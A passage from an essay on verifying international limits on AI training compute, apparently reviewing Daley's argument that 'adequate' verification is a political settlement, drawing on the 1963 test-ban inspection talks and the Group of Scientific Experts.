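All these calculations need figures that engineers can't supply, such as how many days of warning are enough and what chance of missing a violation is acceptable. Daley argues that "adequate" verification is always a political settlement, as it was in the 1963 test-ban talks, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The talks failed to produce a complete ban, and the treaty signed that year didn't cover underground tests.

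Opponents of a ban also exploited real uncertainties. A state could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Nobody knew how practical this was, so critics of the ban assumed it would be very easy and supporters assumed it would be very hard. Daley expects the same dispute over compute. Someone will always be able to propose a cleverer way to hide chips, and some of these objections will expose real faults while others will be attempts to defeat the agreement. He also describes a vicious circle in which fear of espionage limits access, limited access leaves doubt, and doubt leads to demands for more access.

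This weakens the four-premise argument in one respect. A government can accept every calculation and still refuse to start because it has set a standard that no inspector could meet. But insisting on a complete count is also a political choice, and training continues while those who insist on it wait.

Daley treats speed of detection as part of the standard. He writes that a regime that detects a forbidden run only after the party has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". He wants the parties to define a significant breach and its consequences in advance, and to test their methods against agreed threats, with results that independent teams can repeat. Opponents would then find it harder to demand stricter standards whenever agreement was close.

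His precedent is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods for the later treaty banning all nuclear tests. He says there would not be that much time for AI. If algorithms kept improving threefold each year, the tolerable amount of hidden compute in the example above would fall below a single H100 within twelve years.
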